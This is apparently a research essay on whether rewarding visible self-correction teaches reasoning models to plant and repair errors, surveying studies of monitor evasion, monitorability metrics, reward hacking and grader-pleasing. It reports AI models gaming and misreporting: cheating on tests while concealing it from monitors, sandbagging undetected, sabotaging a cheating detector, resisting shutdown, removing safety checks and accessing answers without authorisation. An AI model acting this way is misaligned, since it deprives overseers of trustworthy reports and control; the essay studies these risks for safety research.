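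Less is known about how the large models were rewarded. Boppana and colleagues describe standard reasoning models as trained to get a good final outcome, but note that R1's reward combined several parts. They don't describe GPT-OSS's reward. If these rewards depended mainly on the final answer, training gave no particular incentive to plant errors, and finding little sign of staging in these models isn't evidence of what a bonus would do.

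Many of the other models learned to reason by distillation. Such a model may write "wait" because R1 wrote it in similar places, whatever caused R1 to write it. But Kang and colleagues found that reflections mostly confirm the first answer both in distilled models and in models trained by reinforcement learning.

They also compared two models from the MiroMind-M1 family of open mathematics models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. If training had taught the models to stage errors, we would expect the contribution of reflection to grow more than the accuracy of first answers.

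## What happens to visible reasoning when a monitor's verdict enters the reward?

Several experiments penalized models during training when a monitor caught them cheating. This made the monitor far worse at catching the cheating that remained. A bonus for self-correction carries a related risk, because in both cases training selects text for its effect on a grader.

### Cheating that the monitor no longer catches

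The best-known experiment is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model could cheat by tampering with the tests for its code. Xu (2025) summarises the results in *The Policy Cliff*. Under ordinary training, the model cheated openly, and a monitor reading its reasoning almost always caught it. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that triggered the monitor, it passed the tests honestly more often, but the monitor almost never caught it when it did cheat.

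The penalty is tempting because it increased honest work. But anyone who watched only the monitor would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped. The developer had also lost a useful tool. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite Baker's group among several that found monitors often do substantially better when they can read the reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues produced an extreme case with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on short programming problems to pass the visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor, then picked a version that did both. It hacked the reward in 86.3% of its outputs. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those hacks and 2.9% of the outputs that were not hacks. It therefore flagged about 1.6% of all outputs, and a flagged output was slightly less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. Because the researchers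 selected this version for its concealment, the figures illustrate how bad the problem can get but don't estimate how often it occurs.

### The same score for very different behaviour

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) asked what a developer can conclude when a monitor's score falls to zero. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Python problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. Only the visible test counted towards the reward, so a program that just returned that test's expected answer scored as well as a real solution.

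They put three monitors into the reward, one at a time. Two of them cut the reasoning short, one at five points and the other at a single point, then made the model answer immediately and measured how often that answer matched its final one. Early matches counted as suspicious because the cheat was available from the start. The third monitor was a probe on the model's activations. All three had passed a screening test on saved outputs. Given one hack and one honest solution, they scored the hack as more suspicious between 73% and 78% of the time.

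| Monitor in the reward | Typical score after training | Share of outputs that were hacks, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Probe | About 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answers, five cuts | 0, 0, 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answers, one cut | 0, 0, 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The probe failed because the researchers had validated it at one position in the output but applied it at another during training, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. With the other two monitors, all six runs ended with a median score of exactly 0, yet three of them hacked in at most 16% of outputs and three in at least 88%. Within each row, the runs differed only in their random seed. Average scores didn't reliably track hacking either. With one cut, the run that hacked most had the lowest average score.

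Only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made a near-zero score easy to reach. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often training goes wrong, but they show that a low score can occur with almost any amount of cheating.

A count of successful repairs has the same weakness when the model is rewarded for corrections. The count can rise because the model has become better at finding errors or because it makes more of them, and the developer needs a measurement that isn't part of the reward to tell which.

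### Rewards that agree, and rewards that conflict

Grading reasoning doesn't always damage it. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (2026), sort cases by how the reward on the reasoning relates to the reward on the outcome. According to Zhou and Tao's description of the results, when the two rewards conflict, training can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it. Baker's experiment fits that description. The tests rewarded cheating and the monitor penalised reasoning that revealed it, so a model could earn reward from the tests and avoid the monitor's penalty by cheating without saying so.

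A correction bonus creates no such conflict between the rewards. Suppose one grader rewards a correct final answer and another rewards a visible correction in the reasoning. A model can fully satisfy both by staging a correction, without having to remove anything from the text. However, the two rewards together conflict with the developer's goal of fewer errors. Checking whether the rewards are compatible with each other would therefore not reveal the problem.

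Training can also change reasoning that nobody grades. Zhou and Tao report that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) rewarded only outputs and still produced obfuscated reasoning, and that the obfuscation carried over to tasks outside the training. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit of leaving something out of the answer can spread to the reasoning.

Even training on documents about monitors can have an effect. Haskins and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then on documents that described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obfuscated reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues repeated this training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of cases where one existed, compared with 0.7%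 for the original model. A monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5% of the denials.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models in a coding environment with known loopholes. The models learned to use the loopholes despite being told not to. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without a penalty for drifting from the original model, but not in the run with one. One remedy for staging is a penalty of this kind, which SCoRe uses to protect first attempts. The comparison suggests that this remedy might make the reasoning a less accurate guide to what the model does, but with only two runs, the difference could easily be chance.

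Some training has the opposite effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, confirmed reports that reasoning can become more informative early in training on checkable answers. But the effect depended heavily on the training data, and better performance didn't bring more transparency. They attribute the gains in transparency mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The answers did not come to depend more on the written reasoning.

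### What measures of monitorability record

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a staged correction would score well on most of these measures.

The simplest way is to have another model grade the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues had a language model score reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether a person can follow it unaided), then took the geometric mean as the overall score. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, its average score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 steps, so pressure to save tokens can also remove what a monitor needs. But the reasoning with the planted slip in the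 remainder problem would score 4 on both scales, because it includes the full calculation and anyone can follow it.

Anwar and colleagues also measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, using a method from Du and colleagues (2026). They stop the reasoning at successive points and sample continuations from each one. They count a passage as consequential if adding it changes the probability of the eventual answer by more than a set threshold, which is 10 percentage points in their main results. About 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses to the science questions contained such a passage before any further training. Staged self-correction could raise this figure. On an easy problem, a clean solution may leave the probability of "3" near 100% throughout. A planted "1" would probably lower that probability and the correction would raise it again, so the response would contain two consequential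 passages instead of none.

The third is a training signal as well as a measure. For each prompt, Anwar and colleagues sample several pairs of reasoning and output, and score each pair by how much better its own reasoning predicts its output than the group's reasoning does on average:

score_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here x is the prompt, z_i and o_i are the reasoning and output of pair i, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, and n is the number of pairs. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other pairs. Its average probability is 0.35, so the score is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the score is 0.

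The researchers used this score to retrain their obfuscating Qwen model, with a constraint that discouraged it from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to. Hacking fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor's detection rate on the remaining hacks rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Without the constraint, the detection rate reached 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged a fifth of non-hacking outputs. So training can undo some of the damage, at least when researchers caused it deliberately.

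It would probably have no effect on staging. In the remainder problem, "3" is about equally likely after the clean solution and after the planted slip with its repair, so both would score close to 0 and training would not favor either.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's own measure, a suite of tests for how much a model's reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI has since released datasets and code from this work so other developers can report comparable results, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data.

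### What OpenAI has reported about its own models

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly during reinforcement learning, but has not always managed to follow it. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that automated graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

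Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. Redwood, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have raised. OpenAI's score stayed fairly constant through the affected training, which makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a narrow one. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected outputs and receives a lower reward only for those. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training outputs, so the penalty would affect about 15 outputs in every million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. That might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, with no visible change in the score.

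The review adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. It also warns against focusing on this one error, because spillover from training on outputs or from imitating earlier models may matter more.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI describes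 the drop as "substantial" in the model's system card, which shows that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

The decline does not show that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI describes it as better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depend partly on reading the reasoning, a less monitorable model would receive fewer for the same behaviour. Zhou and Tao's results are a reason to look for evidence in the model's actions.

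The decline also doesn't show that anyone graded Astra's reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so they can do more computation between written tokens. The experts Fortune interviewed did not claim this design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. They worried more about what other companies would build after it.

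At the end of that month OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. It recommended that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's earlier lapse shows that a company can have such a policy and still break it by accident.

### Concealment and staging compared

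A model can learn to obfuscate its reasoning or stage errors without planning to, though the two problems differ in other ways. When a monitor penalizes the cheating it detects, a model that sometimes cheats gets more reward if it doesn't mention it, so training leads the model to mention its cheating less often. A badly designed correction bonus can make slips more common in much the same way.

| | Obfuscated reward hacking | Staged self-correction |
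|---|---|---|
| Effect on the text | Removes a bad sign | Adds a good sign |
| What the reader can't see | The model cheated | The model could have avoided the error |
| Final work | Unsound | Sound, if the repair succeeds |
| What exposes it | Tests that the reward doesn't use | A fall in first-attempt accuracy that the same training without the bonus doesn't produce |

The state of the final work matters most for detection. Zhou and Tao could identify hacking because the final programs failed the hidden tests. If a model planted a bug and then fixed it, the final program would pass them all, so detecting staging requires testing the first attempt too.

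In ordinary use, a staged correction also does much less harm than an obfuscated hack, which delivers broken code that looks fine. The staged correction usually delivers a right answer, but it adds unnecessary text, inflates the model's record of self-correction and occasionally leaves a planted error unrepaired. The harm is more serious if an overseer treats corrections as a reason to trust the model.

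The obfuscation experiments are therefore good evidence that training can break the link between a sign and what it indicates, but weak evidence about how readily models learn to stage errors. A model that already cheats in nearly every output can easily leave something out of its reasoning. To stage an error, a model must make one it would normally avoid and then repair it before training has anything to reinforce.

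Rewarding disclosure is a closer parallel to staged self-correction, because it also rewards the model for adding a good sign to its reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models on prompts containing an intervention that may push the answer towards a particular target. It judges separately whether the answer matches the target and whether the reasoning openly cites the intervention as a reason and commits to the target.

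| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matches the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't match | −2 | 0 |

Once a model has given in to the influence, the reward correctly favors admitting it over hiding it, by 6 points. But a model that resists and has nothing to disclose gets 0. If a model that gives in discloses this with probability s, its average reward is 4s − 2(1 − s), which is above 0 whenever s exceeds one third. On this term alone, a model that discloses reliably gets more reward by giving in than by resisting. Setting the bottom-right cell to 4 as well would remove this incentive. The correction bonus has the same flaw, except that it rewards a repair instead of an admission. The formula doesn't show that any model learned to exploit this, but a rise during training in how often models follow the interventions would suggest it.

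Adding a monitor for staging to the reward would be a poor remedy. In Baker's experiment, the model at first described its cheating, so the monitor had evidence of it. But a monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish a planted error from a real one, so penalising staging would also discourage genuine corrections.

### Why hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't prevent staging in the answer

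Hiding the reasoning from graders works because it removes the reward for how the reasoning looks. This also helps against staged self-correction if the error and the repair both appear in the reasoning. For example, a grader that receives only "The remainder is 3" can't give extra reward for the correction that came before it.

But a model can also make its correction in the part that the grader is meant to read. In SCoRe, both attempts are answers, and the bonus α(r₂ − r₁) depends only on whether each one is right, so a program could compute it without seeing any reasoning. Likewise, a grader that rewards admitting mistakes needs no access to the reasoning to reward a chat reply that gives the remainder as 1 and corrects it to 3 two sentences later. The two reports that come closest to showing staging, from Abbasloo and Cheng and from Cho and colleagues, both concern a first answer that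 got worse. Hiding the reasoning would not have removed the incentive in either case, so the remedy has to come from the reward or the rule for credit assignment.

A model that learns to stage corrections in its answers might also start staging them in its reasoning, as obfuscation spread to the reasoning in the work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues. None of these experiments tests that. If it happened, the reasoning would contain planted errors, and a developer could not conclude that the corrections in it were genuine just because no grader had ever read it.

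The separation also has a drawback. Penalising every wrong step, even one the model later repairs, could discourage planted errors, but it requires a grader to read the steps. When those steps are in the visible reasoning, this is the kind of grading that OpenAI tries to avoid. A model under such a penalty could learn to make fewer errors, or it could learn to leave its errors out of the text and write a tidy solution afterwards. Either would raise its reward, but the second would replace staged errors with hidden ones. If a developer's reward contains no correction bonus, a grader given only the final answer is probably safer, because it gives the model no direct reason to stage or hide errors in its reasoning.

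## Does staging corrections lead on to acting for overseers?

Planting slips in arithmetic does little harm in itself. A model that arranges all its work to impress graders would be a much bigger problem, because developers use graded work to decide how far to trust a model. According to the precursor argument, planting slips can lead a model there:

1. Training rewards the display of repair.
2. The policy learns which displays please a grader, which is more than a fixed habit.
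3. The policy applies that lesson to other tasks and other graders.
4. The tendency grows as models become more capable.

The argument needs all four premises, and a model could satisfy some without the rest. It also assumes that planting slips leads a model to act for its overseers. The same kind of training might instead produce both the slips and a wider concern with graders. A developer would want to know which is true, because removing the correction bonus would stop the process in the first case but only hide a symptom in the second.

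### Rewarding a repair and rewarding its display

SCoRe, as Kumar and colleagues ran it, doesn't reward staging, and even a reward that does may not reward display. When a program grades by comparing answers, the wording of the correction doesn't affect the score. A policy that exploits such a program learns that going from wrong to right scores well, which has little to do with impressing anyone. When a person or a language model reads the reply, a frank "I made a mistake, the remainder is 3" might raise the score by itself. The precursor argument is strongest for these graders, but in the experiments by Abbasloo and Cheng and by Cho and colleagues, programs checked the answers.

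### Three readings of a model that stages corrections

A model that has learned to plant slips and fix them may have picked up a habit of style, writing a slip, a "wait" and a repair wherever a problem resembles the ones it trained on. *Self-Correction Bench* offers some evidence that correcting is partly a learned style. Models that had seen few examples of error and correction in training rarely wrote words like "wait" after their own errors, although they did when judging errors from elsewhere. On one set of mathematics problems, the models wrote 179.5% more of these words after outside errors than after their own. These results don't cover planting errors in order to fix them.

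The model may instead stage more corrections when cues in the task suggest that corrections score well, because training rewarded staging when those cues were present. It would not need to represent a reader to do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable example from programming, in which a model can cheat by following a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how anyone will score it.

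The behaviour may instead depend on who is watching, which is the only case that counts as acting for an overseer in the full sense. The model then represents a reader who will judge its work, stages errors for that reader, and stops when it predicts that nobody will look.

Researchers could distinguish these readings by varying two instructions on problems that the model almost always solves cleanly. One instruction would describe the reasoning either as private or as something a grader will read. The other would describe the grader as valuing either corrections or clean work. The table gives the rate of planted slips that each reading predicts.

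| | Read, corrections valued | Read, clean work valued | Private, corrections valued | Private, clean work valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of style | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Follows the reward | High | Low | High | Low |
| Depends on who is watching | High | Low | Low | Low |

A prompt that presents corrections as valuable but the reasoning as private can help distinguish a model that follows the reward from one that acts for a reader. For example, it might say that good mathematicians catch their own mistakes and that a program will delete the working unread. Only the model that follows the reward would then have a reason to stage corrections.

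Prompts are a crude way to run this test. Mentioning corrections may make them more likely even in a model with nothing but a habit, and a capable model may not believe that its reasoning is private. Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they avoid relying on prompts by changing what the model believes through further training. They train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders want one thing and the developer wants the opposite. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is some feature of the output, the measure is

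grader gap = rate of f (graders want f, developer doesn't) − rate of f (developer wants f, graders don't)

For staging, f would be a deliberate error followed by its correction. If staging were a fixed habit, the gap would be near 0. To test whether being watched matters, researchers would also need some copies that had learned from such documents that somebody reads their reasoning, and others that had learned that nobody does.

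A gap near 0 would not completely rule out that a model acts for its overseers, because models sometimes recognise the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and user as a test and submits code in the style the user prefers.

### Do policies learn what pleases a grader?

Evidence that models learn to act for their overseers predates today's reasoning models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward stands in for people's judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then had up to 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program.

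| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to try. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less.

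These models had learned what pleases a grader, as the precursor argument requires. What they learned also worked on graders they had not trained with, since their wrong programs often passed tests that the human judges wrote themselves. But the experiment did not vary whether anyone was watching, so a policy that merely follows the reward would explain the results just as well. Wen and colleagues also tried a type of probe that is nearly perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. Either the model did not represent its behaviour as deceptive, or the probe could not detect that representation.

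A grader's score can also rise when the model has learned nothing about graders. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge gave feedback and a score, and the author revised. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last drafts had got worse, even though the model's weights never changed. The gap became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so Pan and colleagues suspect that the two roles shared blind spots. If a model judge gives corrections rising scores, a developer therefore cannot assume that the policy has learned to please the judge.

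The experiments by Højmark and colleagues come closer to showing a policy that follows its grader's preferences. They tested several checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) from a run without safety training that was part of the development of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the job. After training on documents in which graders reward finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. After training on documents with these preferences swapped, the same checkpoint broke it 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

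The gap also grew, on average, across 14 evaluations involving trivial matters of coding style. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer. The model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient to whatever it had read. Neither a fixed habit nor a general response to praise would explain this. The figures do not describe the released o3, which went through further training.

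The result has not persuaded everyone. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's Opus can't be pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user, or even fooling a careless judge, because getting the model to act on what such a goal would imply is nearly impossible. According to the post, Opus seems to be "just obeying an overpowering urge". A co-author of the contrastive experiments replied by citing them. Both could be right, since the post is about Opus and the experiments are mostly about o3, which another company trained.

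### How far does reward hacking spread?

Nobody seems to have tested whether staged corrections spread to other behaviour, so the evidence comes from models that learned to cheat. In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Taylor and colleagues built more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring rule, and trained GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate them. The models went on to exploit scoring rules in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. GPT-4.1 also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down.

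MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found more serious effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used documents or prompts to teach a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models, and it learned to cheat. When they asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

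*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a milder result for a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family. The model trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect tampering with the tests, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. Both scored 0% for malicious or unethical answers on 44 prompts meant to draw them out. But the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions it lacked the tools to answer. These false answers became more common as it trained, and less common as the copy trained. The cheating model was also more likely to remove safety checks that blocked its objective.

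The best evidence against cheating spreading into broader misalignment comes from *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 of Taylor's examples and an equal number of ordinary ones. On 150 new tasks that invited cheating, the model scored 63.5 out of 100 for cheating, compared with 20.9 for the original model. On 56 general questions, only 0.8% to 1.4% of coherent answers were misaligned across all versions of the training data, compared with 0.45% for the original model.

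Taylor's group had also found only weak effects on Qwen models, so the choice of model may explain much of this result. Half the training data was ordinary conversation, and Epifano cites work showing that such a mixture can hide misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the training examples.

The studies also measure different kinds of spread, including malicious answers to general questions and a tendency to work for the grader. A model could score 0% on malice and still write everything to please its grader. Epifano's low figures are evidence against the spread of malice, but his model also cheated on new tasks. The spread of grader-pleasing matters more for the precursor argument, and the evidence for that spread is stronger. Højmark and colleagues applied their test to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, its average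 grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

Whether staging corrections would spread to a model's other behavior, as cheating does, depends on why cheating spreads. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the misalignment mostly disappeared if they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, even though the model still exploited them. This suggests that cheating spreads because the model sees it as breaking a rule. A model that plants slips to earn a correction bonus is supplying the visible corrections the developer asked for, and it breaks no rule it has been told about. If rule-breaking is the cause, planting slips should therefore spread less than tampering with tests. But if the developer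 also trains the model to be honest, or tells it to avoid errors, planting slips might break a rule too.

Epifano's main finding was that deleting a quarter of the cheating examples left the cheating score unchanged, while replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points. If a model learned to stage corrections from examples, replacing the planted slips in its training data with clean solutions may likewise undo the habit better than filtering them out.

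### Does the tendency grow with capability?

The most quoted figure on this question comes from the same o3 run. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the model's stated awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during the run. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced the rise. The training had included no alignment tests. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests throughout, so the model was not calling everything an alignment test.

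Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning, correct or not, about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase. In one test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its remarks about evaluation became much more common over the run. When they told it that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment, the remarks did not increase significantly, so the increase depended on the incentive in a way that a verbal tic would not.

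In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same during the run. In one, which gives the model a chance to lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change. But when Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests that had revealed misalignment in MacDiarmid's model, they found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The two models are not directly comparable, however, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare in this part of the o3 run.

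That rarity counts against the precursor argument, because the model came to think more about graders without first learning to cheat successfully at any notable rate. If attention to graders can grow without an exploit, a model doesn't need to plant slips to develop it. This favours the idea that slips would be more a symptom of reward-driven training than a cause of acting for overseers. Højmark and colleagues offer a general reason to expect such growth: working out what the grader wants raises the score in many different environments.

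Longer training is also not quite the same as greater capability. When Pan and colleagues compared models, the result went the other way, with GPT-4 showing a smaller gap between judge and human ratings than GPT-3.5. Both models are weak by current standards, and two are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a stronger model can sometimes be better at serving the real goal as well as at exploiting the grader.

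Later training can change the rate of metagaming again. Between the late checkpoint and the deployed o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying records, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test about deliberately scoring low. The fall may mean the model had become honest for better reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

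In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached a result, so they looked for ways to make a result appear legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

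This is close to the third reading of staged corrections, and it matters much more than a wrong remainder. It shows what capable agents may do when they care about a score they can't earn honestly, but not that each new model cares more. Nothing in METR's account connects the behaviour to rewards for correction. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

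### Following one model from slips to graders

A search has so far found no study that follows a single model from staged corrections to acting for its overseers more widely. It did find related work such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which instead tries to stop bad habits from carrying over from training to deployment. Its method gives the model an explicit description of its evaluator, flaws included, during training and a description of an ideal evaluator during deployment, in the hope that the model will associate its bad habits only with the flawed evaluator.

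For a correction bonus, the developer might describe the training grader as giving extra credit for visible repairs and the deployment grader as wanting only correct work. If the method worked, the model would plant errors only in training. But it would also learn to behave differently for different evaluators, which is the dependence described as a danger in the precursor argument. The developer would be relying on the model to treat the deployment description as true.

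To test the precursor argument directly, researchers could train one model as in the SCoRe experiment, with the bonus on and credit shared between attempts, and another the same way but without the bonus. Once the first model had learned to plant slips, they could measure the grader gap in both models on behavior unrelated to corrections, such as coding style or keeping a promise.

| Result on unrelated tasks | Likely explanation |
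|---|---|
| The gap widens only in the version that plants slips | Learning to stage corrections contributes to wider concern with graders |
| The gap widens equally in both | Reinforcement learning itself produces the concern, and the slips add nothing |
| The gap widens in neither | The slips are a local habit, at least at this scale |

To interpret the first result, the researchers would also need to train a version that earns the same bonus by repairing natural errors. Comparing the two would show whether the concern comes from planting errors or from training with a more elaborate reward. They should also repeat the runs with a language model as the grader, since the policy can learn little about readers from a program that checks remainders.

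### Precursor or harmless quirk?

The case for calling staged corrections a precursor is that each part of the process has been observed somewhere. Training on imperfect graders has taught models to please them, and the models have gone on to do the same with graders they never trained with. In o3, attention to graders grew during training. A model has also made an avoidable error because someone might check its work. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It did not go on to correct this error, so this was not staged self-correction. But a model that will degrade its work to look honest could easily degrade it to look careful, if its grader rewarded that.

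On this view, planted errors are worth taking seriously because they are easy to count. They lower first-attempt accuracy, and the drop is visible in any training log that records it, whereas a model that has learned to please a grader with a confident false argument leaves little trace.

One reason to think staged correction could be a harmless quirk is that little of this evidence involves corrections. The models in these studies learned to cheat, to persuade or to finish tasks by any means. A policy that has learned to write 1 before 3 may have learned a fact about arithmetic solutions and nothing about graders, just as a model that learned to skip difficult tests may have learned only that. This is more likely when the grader is a program, and when no rule forbids deliberate errors. Epifano's Qwen model cheated freely on new tasks but gave almost no malicious answers, so even an undesirable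 habit doesn't necessarily make a model malicious.

The quirk explanation seems more likely for a small model trained on arithmetic with an automatic checker. It is less convincing for a large model whose grader reads its replies and whose other training already rewards close attention to graders. The grader gap would be worth measuring in such a model whether or not it had staged corrections. The o3 checkpoints, for example, had a large gap, and nobody has reported that they staged corrections.

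## How much should an overseer trust a correction it can see?

A visible correction is evidence about the model that wrote it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how common genuine and staged corrections are. With those frequencies, an overseer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate the probability that a given correction is genuine.

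A hypothetical model answers 100 problems, makes a real error on 20 of them, and catches 12 of those errors. It also plants and repairs an error on 10% of the other 80 problems, which adds 8 staged corrections. The overseer sees 20 corrections, 8 of which (40%) are staged. A better model makes a real error on only 5 problems and catches 3. If it also stages corrections on 10% of the other 95, it adds 9.5 on average, so 76% of its visible corrections are staged.

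| Out of 100 problems (invented) | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 20 | 5 |
| Real errors caught | 12 | 3 |
| Staged corrections | 8 | 9.5 |
| Staged share of visible corrections | 40% | 76% |
| Wrong final answers | 8 | 2 |
| True catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Catch rate the overseer would infer | 71% | 86% |

The staged share rises because a better model has fewer real errors to catch and more clean problems on which to plant one. If e is the share of problems with a real error, c the share of those errors that the model catches, and s the staging rate on the remaining problems, then

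staged corrections / genuine corrections = s(1 − e) / (c × e)

With c and s fixed, this ratio grows without limit as e approaches 0.

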